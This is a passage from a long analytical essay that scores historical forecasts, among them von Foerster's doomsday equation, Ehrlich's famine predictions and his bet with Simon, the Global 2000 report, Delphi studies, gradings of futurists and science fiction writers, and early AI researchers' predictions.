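The exponent is almost 1, so the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960 about 67 years remained, so the next doubling would take about 34 years, the one after it 17 years, and the one after that eight or nine. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into the years before the end of 2026, whereas exponential growth never reaches infinity because all its doublings take equally long.

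For 1960, the equation's denominator is 66.87^0.99, or 64.1, which gives a population of 2.8 billion. For 2025, the denominator is 1.87^0.99, or 1.86, which gives 96 billion.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the equation implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
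| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

For thirty years the equation did rather well, and its errors were mostly underestimates of the population. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists on his website a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the equation began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

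World population growth peaked at about 2.1 per cent a year around 1970 and then slowed, while the equation required it to keep rising. By 1980 the actual rate had fallen below the required one. Anyone who compared the two rates could have seen the failure coming more than ten years before it appeared in the totals.

The equation failed because people had fewer children. Women had about 5.3 children on average in 1963 and about 2.2 in 2023. According to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), global fertility has probably fallen for the first time below the level at which each generation replaces itself. Alexander's *1960* (2019) explains the earlier acceleration as a cycle in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. The cycle broke when richer societies stopped turning their wealth into larger families. Some forecasts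 of AI progress use the same type of curve as the equation.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but unfair to the paper. Its last section discusses a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the average family at just above two children, and mentions laws and heavy taxes as possible means. Von Foerster did not foresee that in most countries fertility would fall without much compulsion.

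Von Foerster did not mean the date, 13 November 2026, seriously. The paper's subtitle makes the result conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. The fitted date had an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, and Cohen explains that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, written when the paper came out, reported that he did not believe in an infinite population. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks its purpose was to show that past data cannot predict a system that adapts (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, 2026). That reading fits von Foerster's other work, although it also means that no outcome could have counted against the paper.

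One claim in the paper does deserve criticism. The three researchers took confidence from having to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last observation, but that figure measures years, not population growth. On their own curve, population grew 29-fold between the year 0 and 1960 and would have grown another 34-fold by 2025, so they were extrapolating over more growth than their data covered. The curve was also bound to fail before its end date. From about 2007 it implied that population would grow by more than 50 per 1,000 people a year. Birth rates above that level are rare even in the fastest-growing countries, so the world could not have grown that fast even if nobody had died.

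### Ehrlich's famines

Von Foerster and his colleagues expected technology to keep people fed for at least three more generations. They were much more accurate on that point than Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist at Stanford University. Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) with his wife Anne, whom the publisher did not credit. They wrote it in "three weeks of evenings", according to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth*. The book sold 3 million copies, and Ehrlich appeared about 20 times on *The Tonight Show*, one of America's most popular television programmes.

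The prologue to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* opened by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". Ehrlich wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever emergency programmes governments started, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. In a 1967 *New Scientist* article, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*, he had predicted the famines over a longer period, between 1970 and 1985.

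Famines killed people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere in the 1970s, but estimates of the toll run to a few million. The death rate provides an independent check. In 1968 the world had 3.5 billion people and 12 deaths a year per 1,000, or about 42 million deaths a year. If 200 million people had starved over the following decade, the extra 20 million deaths a year would have raised the rate by almost half. Instead, the rate fell, and by 2023 it was 8 per 1,000.

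These rates are standard figures, though they come from a hostile obituary in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*. The obituary adds that farmers now supply over a third more calories per person than in the 1960s, and that life expectancy rose from 57 years in 1968 to 73 in 2023. It also reports that undernourishment in developing countries fell from 37 per cent around 1970 to 8.2 per cent in 2024. Undernourishment did fall, but the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because the 8.2 per cent matches the United Nations estimate for the whole world.

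Ehrlich's wording left him much less room to defend his forecast than the Meadows team had. He wrote that the famines would come whatever governments did. Taken literally, that also rules out the defence that his warning helped avert them.

Paul Ehrlich's certainty supported his policies. He wanted population control in the United States through incentives and penalties, "but by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". His proposals for other countries went further. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objects to a tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that called Ehrlich a visionary, noting that he favoured pressing India to sterilise men who already had enough children, with American helicopters and surgical instruments to help.

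During the state of emergency of 1975–77, Indian officials sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure or by force. It is hard to establish how much Ehrlich contributed, because India had run an official family planning programme since 1952 and its government had its own reasons. According to *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, which *Nature* published a week after his death in March 2026, his overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. The obituary is otherwise respectful and credits him as a pioneer in the study of co-evolution, the way species shape each other's evolution.

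Ehrlich never gave up the main argument. In a 2009 essay, he and Anne wrote that the book's scenarios were aids to thought that readers mistook for predictions, and that its most serious flaw was too much optimism about the future. The first point is fair to the chapters that tell invented stories about possible wars and famines, but not to the prologue, which states flatly what will happen in the coming decade. The critics cited in Stanford Magazine complain most about Ehrlich's refusal to admit error.

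After Ehrlich's death, his defenders mostly praised his motives and said less about his accuracy. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) emphasises his belief that scientists had a responsibility to speak out. *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* (Nater, 2026), from a campaign group he co-founded, mentions his forecast of mass starvation and calls *The Population Bomb* controversial.

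The World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* claims that he drew attention to a dramatic increase in the number of hungry people that other analysts ignored. But the estimated number of undernourished people was lower in 2024 than around 1970. Around 1970, 37 per cent of the roughly 2.6 billion people in developing countries were undernourished, or more than 950 million. In 2024, 8.2 per cent of the world's population was undernourished, or about 670 million. Ehrlich was right that hunger was widespread and that richer countries gave it too little attention, but he was wrong about the trend.

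### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought that scarcity would raise prices and that the response to higher prices, which World3 left out, would relieve the scarcity. In *Social Science Quarterly*, he offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials, including grain and oil, would not become more expensive in the long run. Ehrlich accepted a smaller version of the bet in 1980 and, with advice from the scientists John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten as the materials.

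The two men put $200 on each metal and compared its inflation-adjusted price in September 1980 with that in September 1990. The payment was

200 × the sum, over the five metals, of (1990 price / 1980 price − 1)

Simon would pay Ehrlich if the total was positive, and Ehrlich would pay Simon if it was negative. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) gives the example of copper, whose price fell by about 24 per cent, costing Ehrlich $48. The terms favoured Ehrlich in one respect. Because prices cannot fall below zero, he could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

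All five metals became cheaper, the basket lost almost 58 per cent of its value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. In Our World in Data's yearly averages, tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 per cent, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly. The falls in these averages are too small to add up to $576, so the September prices that settled the bet must have dropped further.

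Many people took the result of the bet as proof that resources were not running out. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested this by replaying the bet with US Geological Survey prices for every ten-year period from 1900–1910 to 1998–2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. With 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5 per cent of 84. The real bet fell in one of his 15 worst decades, and his best was the decade to 2008.

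The percentages are less reliable than they look because the periods overlap. The bet of 1950–60 shares nine years with the bet of 1951–61, so the 99 periods contain only about ten separate decades of evidence. The results also depend on the end date. In a 2009 draft with data up to 2007, Kiel and colleagues found an average gain of 10.5 per cent. The published version added one more year of data, at the height of a commodity boom, and the average rose by more than two percentage points.

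Other ways of scoring the bet shift the odds in either direction.

| Replay | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | All ten-year periods, 1900–2008, prices adjusted for inflation | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, one decade at a time since 1900 | About even |
| HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* | Prices measured in hours of blue-collar work | Simon wins 54.2% |

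HumanProgress, a pro-market project, divides each price by the hourly pay of manual workers. This favours Simon, because pay rose faster than consumer prices over the century. The method is a reasonable way to measure what a metal costs a worker, but a poorer way to measure scarcity, since wages can rise for reasons unrelated to mining. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale, in which Simon sold Ehrlich's metals at the 1980 price and had to buy them back in 1990. They conclude that if Ehrlich had chosen his metals carefully, using only what he could have known in 1980, he should have won the bet more often than not.

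Ten years of prices were therefore a weak test of two theories about the long run. Our World in Data finds longer records more informative. The prices of the five metals have risen and fallen since 1900 with little overall change, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. The Hoover Institution reports that the world had 19 billion tons of iron ore reserves in 1950, mined 37.6 billion tons over the next fifty years, and still had 140 billion tons of reserves in 2000. Simon's account of how people respond to scarcity fits these numbers much better than Ehrlich's.

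In *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, Lawn (2010) objects that prices measure only how scarce one resource is relative to others. If every resource became scarcer at the same pace, their relative prices need not change. That is a good reason to doubt that metal prices could settle whether the world as a whole is approaching its limits. The objection applies equally to rising prices, so Ehrlich could not have proved much by winning. Neither outcome would have tested his warnings of famine, because he bet on metals and left out the grain that Simon offered.

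Donella Meadows compared the bet with one that the pessimist won. The climate scientist James Hansen bet a sceptic $100 that record warmth was coming, and collected within six months, when 1990 turned out to be the hottest year on all three measures they had chosen. The loser said Hansen had "lucked out" and did not change his mind. Losers on either side can easily blame bad luck, and one bet is seldom enough to show that they are wrong.

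Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a rematch. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed 15 new bets in the 1990s, and in *Truth Serum*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan is struck by how mild they were, without the hyperbole of 1968. Caplan's explanation is that betting makes people more careful, but Ehrlich may instead have learned from losing the first bet. In either case, he could state measurable claims clearly when he had money at risk.

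### A government forecast for 2000

The State Department and the White House Council on Environmental Quality published *The Global 2000 Report* in 1980, three years after President Carter asked for it. The report forecast that the world's population would grow by 55 per cent, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000.

The actual population in 2000 was between 6.1 and 6.2 billion, so the forecast was 3 or 4 per cent too high. This was partly easy, since most people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1975. Growth is a stricter test. The report's figure implied 2.25 billion additional people, and the world gained a little over 2 billion, so it overestimated growth by about a tenth.

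The government's forecast was still more accurate than simple methods. If the population had kept growing from 1975 at the annual rate of around 1970, 2.1 per cent, the world would have had 6.9 billion people in 2000, and the doomsday equation gives the same number. The government's forecasters did better because they assumed growth would slow to an average of about 1.8 per cent a year.

The forecast is also unusually easy to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes it as one of a few old forecasts precise enough to score. Another, from 1980, that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, was harder to check because the available sources gave no figure for that year. Muehlhauser found that old long-range studies rarely attached probabilities to their forecasts, and that apparently nobody connected with even the best-known studies had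 gone back to check their forecasts.

The report's other forecasts did worse. It projected that food prices, after inflation, would roughly double between 1970 and 2000, but they fell. It also drew on an estimate by the biologist Thomas Lovejoy that between a seventh and a fifth of the earth's species would be extinct by 2000. Biologists have not catalogued most species, so nobody can count the losses directly, but documented extinctions are far below that share. Unlike births and deaths, which follow regular patterns over 25 years, prices and extinctions depend on how people respond, and the forecasters had no tested model of that.

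Simon and Kahn edited the best-known answer, *The Resourceful Earth*, published in 1984 after Kahn's death. Carter's officials had summarised their findings by saying that if present trends continued, the world in 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and less stable ecologically. Simon and Kahn reversed that sentence, predicting a world less crowded (though with more people), less polluted and more stable. Both sides claimed only to extend present trends, but they reached opposite conclusions because Simon and Kahn relied on long historical series, such as a century of mostly falling resource prices, while the government's forecasters gave more weight to the pressures of the 1970s.

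Simon and Kahn were right about food and metal prices in 2000 but wrong about the atmosphere. They saw no sign of unusual or threatening changes in the climate, and Hansen won his bet six years later. Long price series were a good guide to traded goods but a bad one to the air, which has no price. Nordhaus had made the same distinction in his criticism of World3.

### Mechanism, date and tone

These forecasts went wrong in different ways. A forecaster can misunderstand the cause of events, misjudge their timing, or claim more certainty than the evidence allows. The trend after the deadline can help separate a mistake about the date from a mistake about the cause. The forecaster may have had the cause right if the event is still approaching, only more slowly, but if the trend has turned away from the event, a later deadline would not make the forecast correct.

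| Forecast | Cause | Date | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite population in 2026 (von Foerster) | Wrong, since growth slowed as numbers rose | Partly a joke | Playful, with a margin of error |
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s (Ehrlich) | Wrong, since food supply outgrew population | Wrong, and the event has receded | Certain |
| Dearer metals by 1990 (Ehrlich) | Doubtful, since prices show little long-run trend | An unlucky decade | Precise, with money at stake |
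| 6.35 billion people in 2000 (*Global 2000*) | Right | Right | Conditional |
| Food prices double by 2000 (*Global 2000*) | Wrong | Wrong | Conditional |

For fifty years, hunger and death rates have moved away from Ehrlich's forecast of famines, which makes the forecast hard to defend as a mistake about timing. Population is also approaching a peak, which the United Nations expects to be just over 10 billion around 2080. Reason cites other projections that put the peak at about 9.2 billion near the middle of the century.

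The size of a forecast's error has had surprisingly little to do with how the forecast was received. Von Foerster's equation gave a population figure for 2025 that was nearly 12 times too high, yet *Science* revisited the paper respectfully in 2026, and Rocha remembers von Foerster with affection. *The Global 2000 Report* had the most accurate population figure of these warnings and used measured language, but a critic still dismissed it as "globaloney", and Rejeski and Olson write that it "fed shredders in the Reagan White House". Its opponents disliked what it implied about the role of government.

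The certainty of Ehrlich's warnings did the most damage. Reason and the Washington Examiner both built their obituaries around his lines on mass starvation, written 58 years earlier, and gave far less space to his reasoning about food supply. Because the same certainty had won him his audience, he lost more credibility with critics and economists than with the public. It also made the policies worse. A one-in-three chance of famine would have been reason enough to ask for more farm research and free contraception, but only someone sure that hundreds of millions would die could present compulsory sterilisation as the kinder choice. People who were sterilised could not get their fertility back when the forecast failed.

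## Scoring old predictions about technology

Anyone can check a population forecast for 2000 against census results, but scoring a technology forecast requires somebody to decide whether "limited weather control" or a "high-IQ machine" ever arrived. Several people have graded such forecasts in bulk, and their scores for long-range forecasters range from 3 to 86 per cent correct. Much of that spread comes from the graders' rules and their choice of forecasts.

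### Kahn's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each one independently on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that came true
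3. "Not Yet", something that might still happen
4. "Oops", simply wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining were among the worst-rated.

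The pass mark can produce odd results. If seven judges chose "Okay" and one chose "Not Yet", the average would be about 2.1, and the forecast would fail even though seven of the eight thought it had come true. If four chose "Bingo" and four chose "Not Yet", the average would be exactly 2, and the forecast would pass. Muehlhauser, who reviewed Albright's results in 2016, also had doubts about averaging the ranks but guessed that it made little difference to the overall picture. The judges disagreed most about loosely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

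Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that a responsible expert could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. That could mean they expected 90 of the 100 to arrive, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser resolves the ambiguity with a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener gave even odds, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so each innovation on the first list should have had a probability above 83 per cent. Kahn and Wiener should therefore have expected at least 83 of the 100 to come true, nearly twice as many as did.

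Kahn and Wiener's calibration was very poor, even compared with that of untrained people, who tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure of their answers to fairly hard general knowledge questions in experiments. Kahn and Wiener could point to their preface, which denied trying to predict particular aspects of the future, but the odds they quoted are hard to read as anything but predictions.

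Albright sorted the innovations into nine groups and found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other group did better than about 50 per cent. He thinks this is because computing parts had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend that then continued. The economist Kay (1998) had noticed the same split in *The future is not what it used to be*. Someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little in only one large field, electronics. Kay also noted that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but customers did not want them, so a technically sound forecast could still be wrong about what people would use.

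### How the Delphi forecasts turned out

Gordon (2016), who ran RAND's 1964 Delphi study with Helmer, looks back at its forecasts in *The Delphi Method*. He gives 13 examples of forecasts that were on target, including organ transplants, automated translation, centralised data banks and oral contraceptives. His five "big misses" are fusion power, general immunisation, limited weather control, a landing on Mars and a world population below 6 billion in 2000. He calls the review cursory, and it does not check whether the successes arrived on time. Some of them were also easy to predict. For example, American doctors were already prescribing the contraceptive pill in 1964.

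RAND's own retrospective is similar. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) credits the panel with predicting artificial organs and grammar-checking software. She finds its population forecast wrong by about 80 years, because the panel expected 8 billion people in 2100 and the world had 7.8 billion in 2020. She also recalls the panellist who expected armies to lift enemy troops off the ground by controlling gravity. Selected examples like these cannot give a hit rate, because nobody knows how many forecasts the writer left out.

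Researchers have followed up other Delphi studies more carefully. In 1987 Frederick Parente asked 50 professionals in cognitive rehabilitation, the treatment of mental abilities after brain injury, about 31 possible developments in their field. Thirty years later Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, checked national databases and polled 12 more practitioners. The panel had correctly predicted whether a development would occur roughly 80 per cent of the time, and its dates were within one to five years. Most of its mistakes were developments it expected that never happened. This is the best result for Delphi over three decades, but it comes from a single profession forecasting its own practice, which its members partly control. One of the two graders had also run the original study.

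Two other checks were less favourable. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and after only eight years many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Yokoo and Okuwada (*Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, 2012) compared past Japanese Delphi surveys with later events and concluded that the surveys were useful for suggesting the direction of technology, though more for some subjects than others.

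The harshest attack on Delphi was Sackman's (1974) critique of its method in *Delphi Assessment*, a RAND report for the US Air Force that he expanded into the book *Delphi Critique* the following year. He judged about 150 Delphi studies by the standards that psychologists apply to questionnaires and experiments, and found that they fell short on nearly every count. Organisers had no consistent definition of an expert, and experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. He thought the feedback between rounds pushed people into agreement instead of persuading them. He recommended that companies and governments drop the method until experiments had shown that it worked.

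Sackman did not check any forecasts against events, and he conceded that he had only suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. His strongest point was that organisers rarely tied their questions to anything they could later check. Experiments have not settled whether Delphi is reliable either, partly because they often test a simplified version. Rowe (2001) notes that laboratory studies commonly ask for a single number without written reasons, which removes the exchange of arguments that was supposed to make Delphi work.

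### Seven obstacles to learning from the record

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye et al. (2013) tested whether nine attributes of technology forecasts were related to their accuracy. Only two made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate if they covered shorter periods or used quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation. Expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether an event would happen, and quantitative ones about when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, even though critics often accuse them of optimism.

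Muehlhauser, who worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He commissioned the same research team to study only long-range ones. The result, by Mullins in 2018, followed a plan that the researchers had registered in advance. Muehlhauser still found it hard to learn from, as he did the other systematic gradings he could find, including a 2011 evaluation by Parente and Anderson-Parente. He gave seven reasons:

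1. Forecasters often word their claims too vaguely for anyone to judge them.
2. Even when the claim is precise, the data to check it may not exist.
3. Forecasters seldom say how confident they are.
4. There is usually no simple method to compare them with, so nobody knows how hard the forecasts were.
5. They had little incentive to be accurate.
6. Few studies can show why one forecast did better than another.
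7. Old forecasts may be too unlike present ones to teach much about them.

The first obstacle is vague wording, as Mullins's own material shows. Statistics could settle a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, or a 1987 forecast that 52.0 per cent of German women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. But a 1964 forecast predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how often a reliable forecast would be right. Another predicted general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which might mean one universal vaccine or several common ones. Gordon lists very similar items, counting more reliable weather forecasts as a hit and general immunisation as a miss. Muehlhauser thinks neither verdict is possible without first deciding what the words meant.

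The main problem with the hit rates is that there is nothing to compare them with. Someone who predicts only that the sun will rise scores 100 per cent. Two of the studies that Muehlhauser found report overall accuracy of 76 and 37 per cent, but the forecasters who scored 37 per cent could be the better ones if their questions were harder. The 45 per cent that Albright found for Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations would be far more informative if someone had polled educated people about the same list in 1967.

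### Three science fiction writers

Muehlhauser's colleague Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and some readers replied that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. In 2022 he took a simpler approach and commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The three were famous for their stories, so choosing them did not favour people whose forecasts had come true.

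Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and left out their fiction. Arb and its paid contractors picked out the predictions and marked each one as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Arb offered readers five dollars for each error they found. Karnofsky ignored the few predictions that looked less than 30 years ahead.

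Asimov got about half of his predictions right, and Karnofsky thought many of them were detailed and far from obvious. Clarke was right about as often, but his successes were less impressive. Heinlein got about 35 per cent right, a record Karnofsky called really bad after allowing for difficulty. Heinlein made extravagant forecasts about space travel and safe ones about things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. He also predicted both that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that medicine would conquer it, so one of the two was bound to be right.

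Karnofsky concluded that the record looked "fine", by which he meant mediocre but good enough to refute the claim that thinking about the distant future is useless. He added that the three writers had hardly tried, giving no probabilities and few reasons, while current AI forecasters spend thousands of hours on evidence and counterarguments.

### Dan Luu's stricter marking

The same year, the engineer Dan Luu came to nearly the opposite view. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people who suited his argument, and he graded their predictions as written. He gave no credit for predictions that were roughly right or came true a few years late, and he did not score claims that something "may" happen, since no outcome could contradict them. Several futurists, including Alvin Toffler, had written too vaguely to score. Luu then added some people from outside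 the list whose predictions he remembered as good.

| Forecaster | What Luu graded | Correct | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list | 7% | Progress accelerates in every field |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% | Quantum physics, computers and biotechnology |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% | Extending current trends |
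| Steve Yegge, programmer | 9 predictions from 2004 | 50% | Close knowledge of the software industry |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 23 bets, by his own count | 100% | Betting against extreme claims |

The last two rows are a weak comparison. Yegge mostly predicted five to ten years ahead, and Luu picked him because he already seemed to have been right. Caplan mostly bet on the safe side, and he won one bet, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, by a month. Luu admits that choosing from memory introduced bias, but answers that even the futurists' short-range predictions were nowhere near 50 per cent accurate.

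Luu also objected that Karnofsky, in reading Arb's results, left the whole middle category out of his percentages. If a writer made 100 predictions, of which 40 were right, 40 wrong, 15 near misses and 5 ambiguous, Karnofsky's method gives 40 out of 80, or 50 per cent. Luu drops only the ambiguous ones and counts near misses as wrong, which gives 40 out of 95, or 42 per cent. He also found that Arb had marked as right some statements that Luu would not call predictions, including a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport.

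Even after these corrections, Luu thought the three novelists did much better than the futurists on his own list. He and Karnofsky disagree more deeply about what a decent score by amateurs would show. Karnofsky thinks it makes careful modern forecasts more believable. Luu replies that stating probabilities does not help if the forecaster misreads the evidence, and he accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. Luu's criticism of the arithmetic is sound, but a reader could accept it and still agree with Karnofsky that getting around 40 per cent of difficult predictions right, decades ahead, is better than blind guessing. Neither man could measure difficulty except by judgment. Karnofsky also disagreed with Arb about difficulty, when Arb lowered the rating of a Clarke forecast that he thought more impressive than those that kept the higher rating.

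### One record, 86 per cent or 7

Kurzweil's predictions have received very different scores. According to a widely repeated claim, 115 of his 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off, for a combined 86 per cent. Luu found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 per cent. When he included a few borderline cases, the figure was 7 of 62, or 11 per cent.

Part of the gap exists because Luu scored far fewer than 147 predictions. He used the Wikipedia list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure. But he thinks it extremely implausible that scoring the rest would close the gap, and his examples support this. Kurzweil expected artificial legs that let paralysed people walk and telephones that translate speech by the early 2000s. Neither was in ordinary use by 2010. The predictions that came true were mostly modest,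 such as the continued spread of cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people.

Machine translation is a success on Gordon's list and a failure on Luu's. Both verdicts are reasonable, because Gordon asked whether automated translation ever arrived and Luu asked whether it worked by the stated date. Gordon's question might be enough for a government planning research, but the date would have mattered a great deal to someone who bought shares in translation companies in 2000.

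Even with many judges, the score for a set of predictions depends on how the votes are combined. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong published volunteers' ratings of 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false. Karnofsky took from this that 12 per cent were true, but Luu went back to the data and found that this was the share of all votes cast for "true". When he averaged the votes on each prediction, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true", while 32 scored 4.5 or worse. If ten judges rated ten predictions and each prediction got a single "true" vote, a tenth of the votes would be "true", but none of the predictions would be rated true on average.

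Futurists tend to give their own predictions high scores. The futurist Andy Hines reports on the blog Hinesight a score of about 67 per cent for himself and his colleagues, and about the same for Edward Cornish of the World Future Society. He then reread Albright's study and described it as cold water in his face.

Software could at least apply the same rules to everybody. Jonny Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tested this for the forecasting group Sage with OpenAI models from 2024. He gave a model a newspaper article by Asimov and asked it to find the predictions and score them on Arb's scale. It found 15 predictions, which included matches for 10 of Arb's 14. The model gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb, and where they differed, it tended to be harsher.

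The test covered only ten predictions from one article, and Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, which partly explains the agreement. Newer models would probably read the article more consistently, but someone would still have to specify whether a near miss counts, which Luu and Karnofsky disagreed about.

### Computing, expertise and big ideas

The graders agree most clearly that forecasts about computers did better than others. Albright found this, and so did Fye et al., who found the same advantage for robots but could not explain it from their data. However, the futurists in Luu's sample went wrong largely because of computers. Many took Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to mean that everything connected with computers would double every 18 months. By the late 1990s, university lecturers were already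 warning students that processor speeds could not keep rising as they had.

The two findings are compatible. A steady fall in the cost of computing made it fairly safe in 1967 to forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere, but forecasters could not tell from it what else would follow. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would become much cheaper, and he concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, although he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

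Luu mainly attributes the failures to futurists applying one favourite idea to every subject. Kaku relied heavily on quantum physics, so he expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would soon rise by more than a year annually. The actual figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and growth had been slowing. Pessimists were no better. When the 1970s passed without the famines he had predicted, Ehrlich changed the opening of his book to read "1970s and 1980s". Luu wrote nearly all of his analysis before reading the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, which uses quite different data to reach a similar conclusion about big ideas.

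Luu's other conclusion, that good forecasters know their subject in depth, has weaker support. His best evidence is a set of internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s in which Bill Gates and other executives foresaw how the internet would develop, including that the browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. The executives had excellent information about an industry they were helping to shape. Luu also points out that Gates's successor, Steve Ballmer, had equally good information but said there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining a significant market share.

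*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found no such benefit in a broader sample. Wise judged that fewer than half of the American predictions he examined had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Together with Sackman's finding about laypeople, this suggests that expert status alone does little to improve accuracy. Understanding the mechanism behind a trend may still help, but Wise did not measure that.

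### What AI researchers expected, 1956 to 1984

Many early forecasts of human-level AI came from the field's founders, which makes these forecasts a hard test of whether expertise helps. In another 2016 study, Muehlhauser traced the best-known ones to their original sources to check whether AI researchers had been as over-optimistic as people say.

In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human mind around 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had moved 16 years later in eight years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

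Two of the most quoted examples of overoptimistic AI predictions are misleading. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he explained that people would keep an economic advantage in work that needed flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in services that depend on meeting face to face. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

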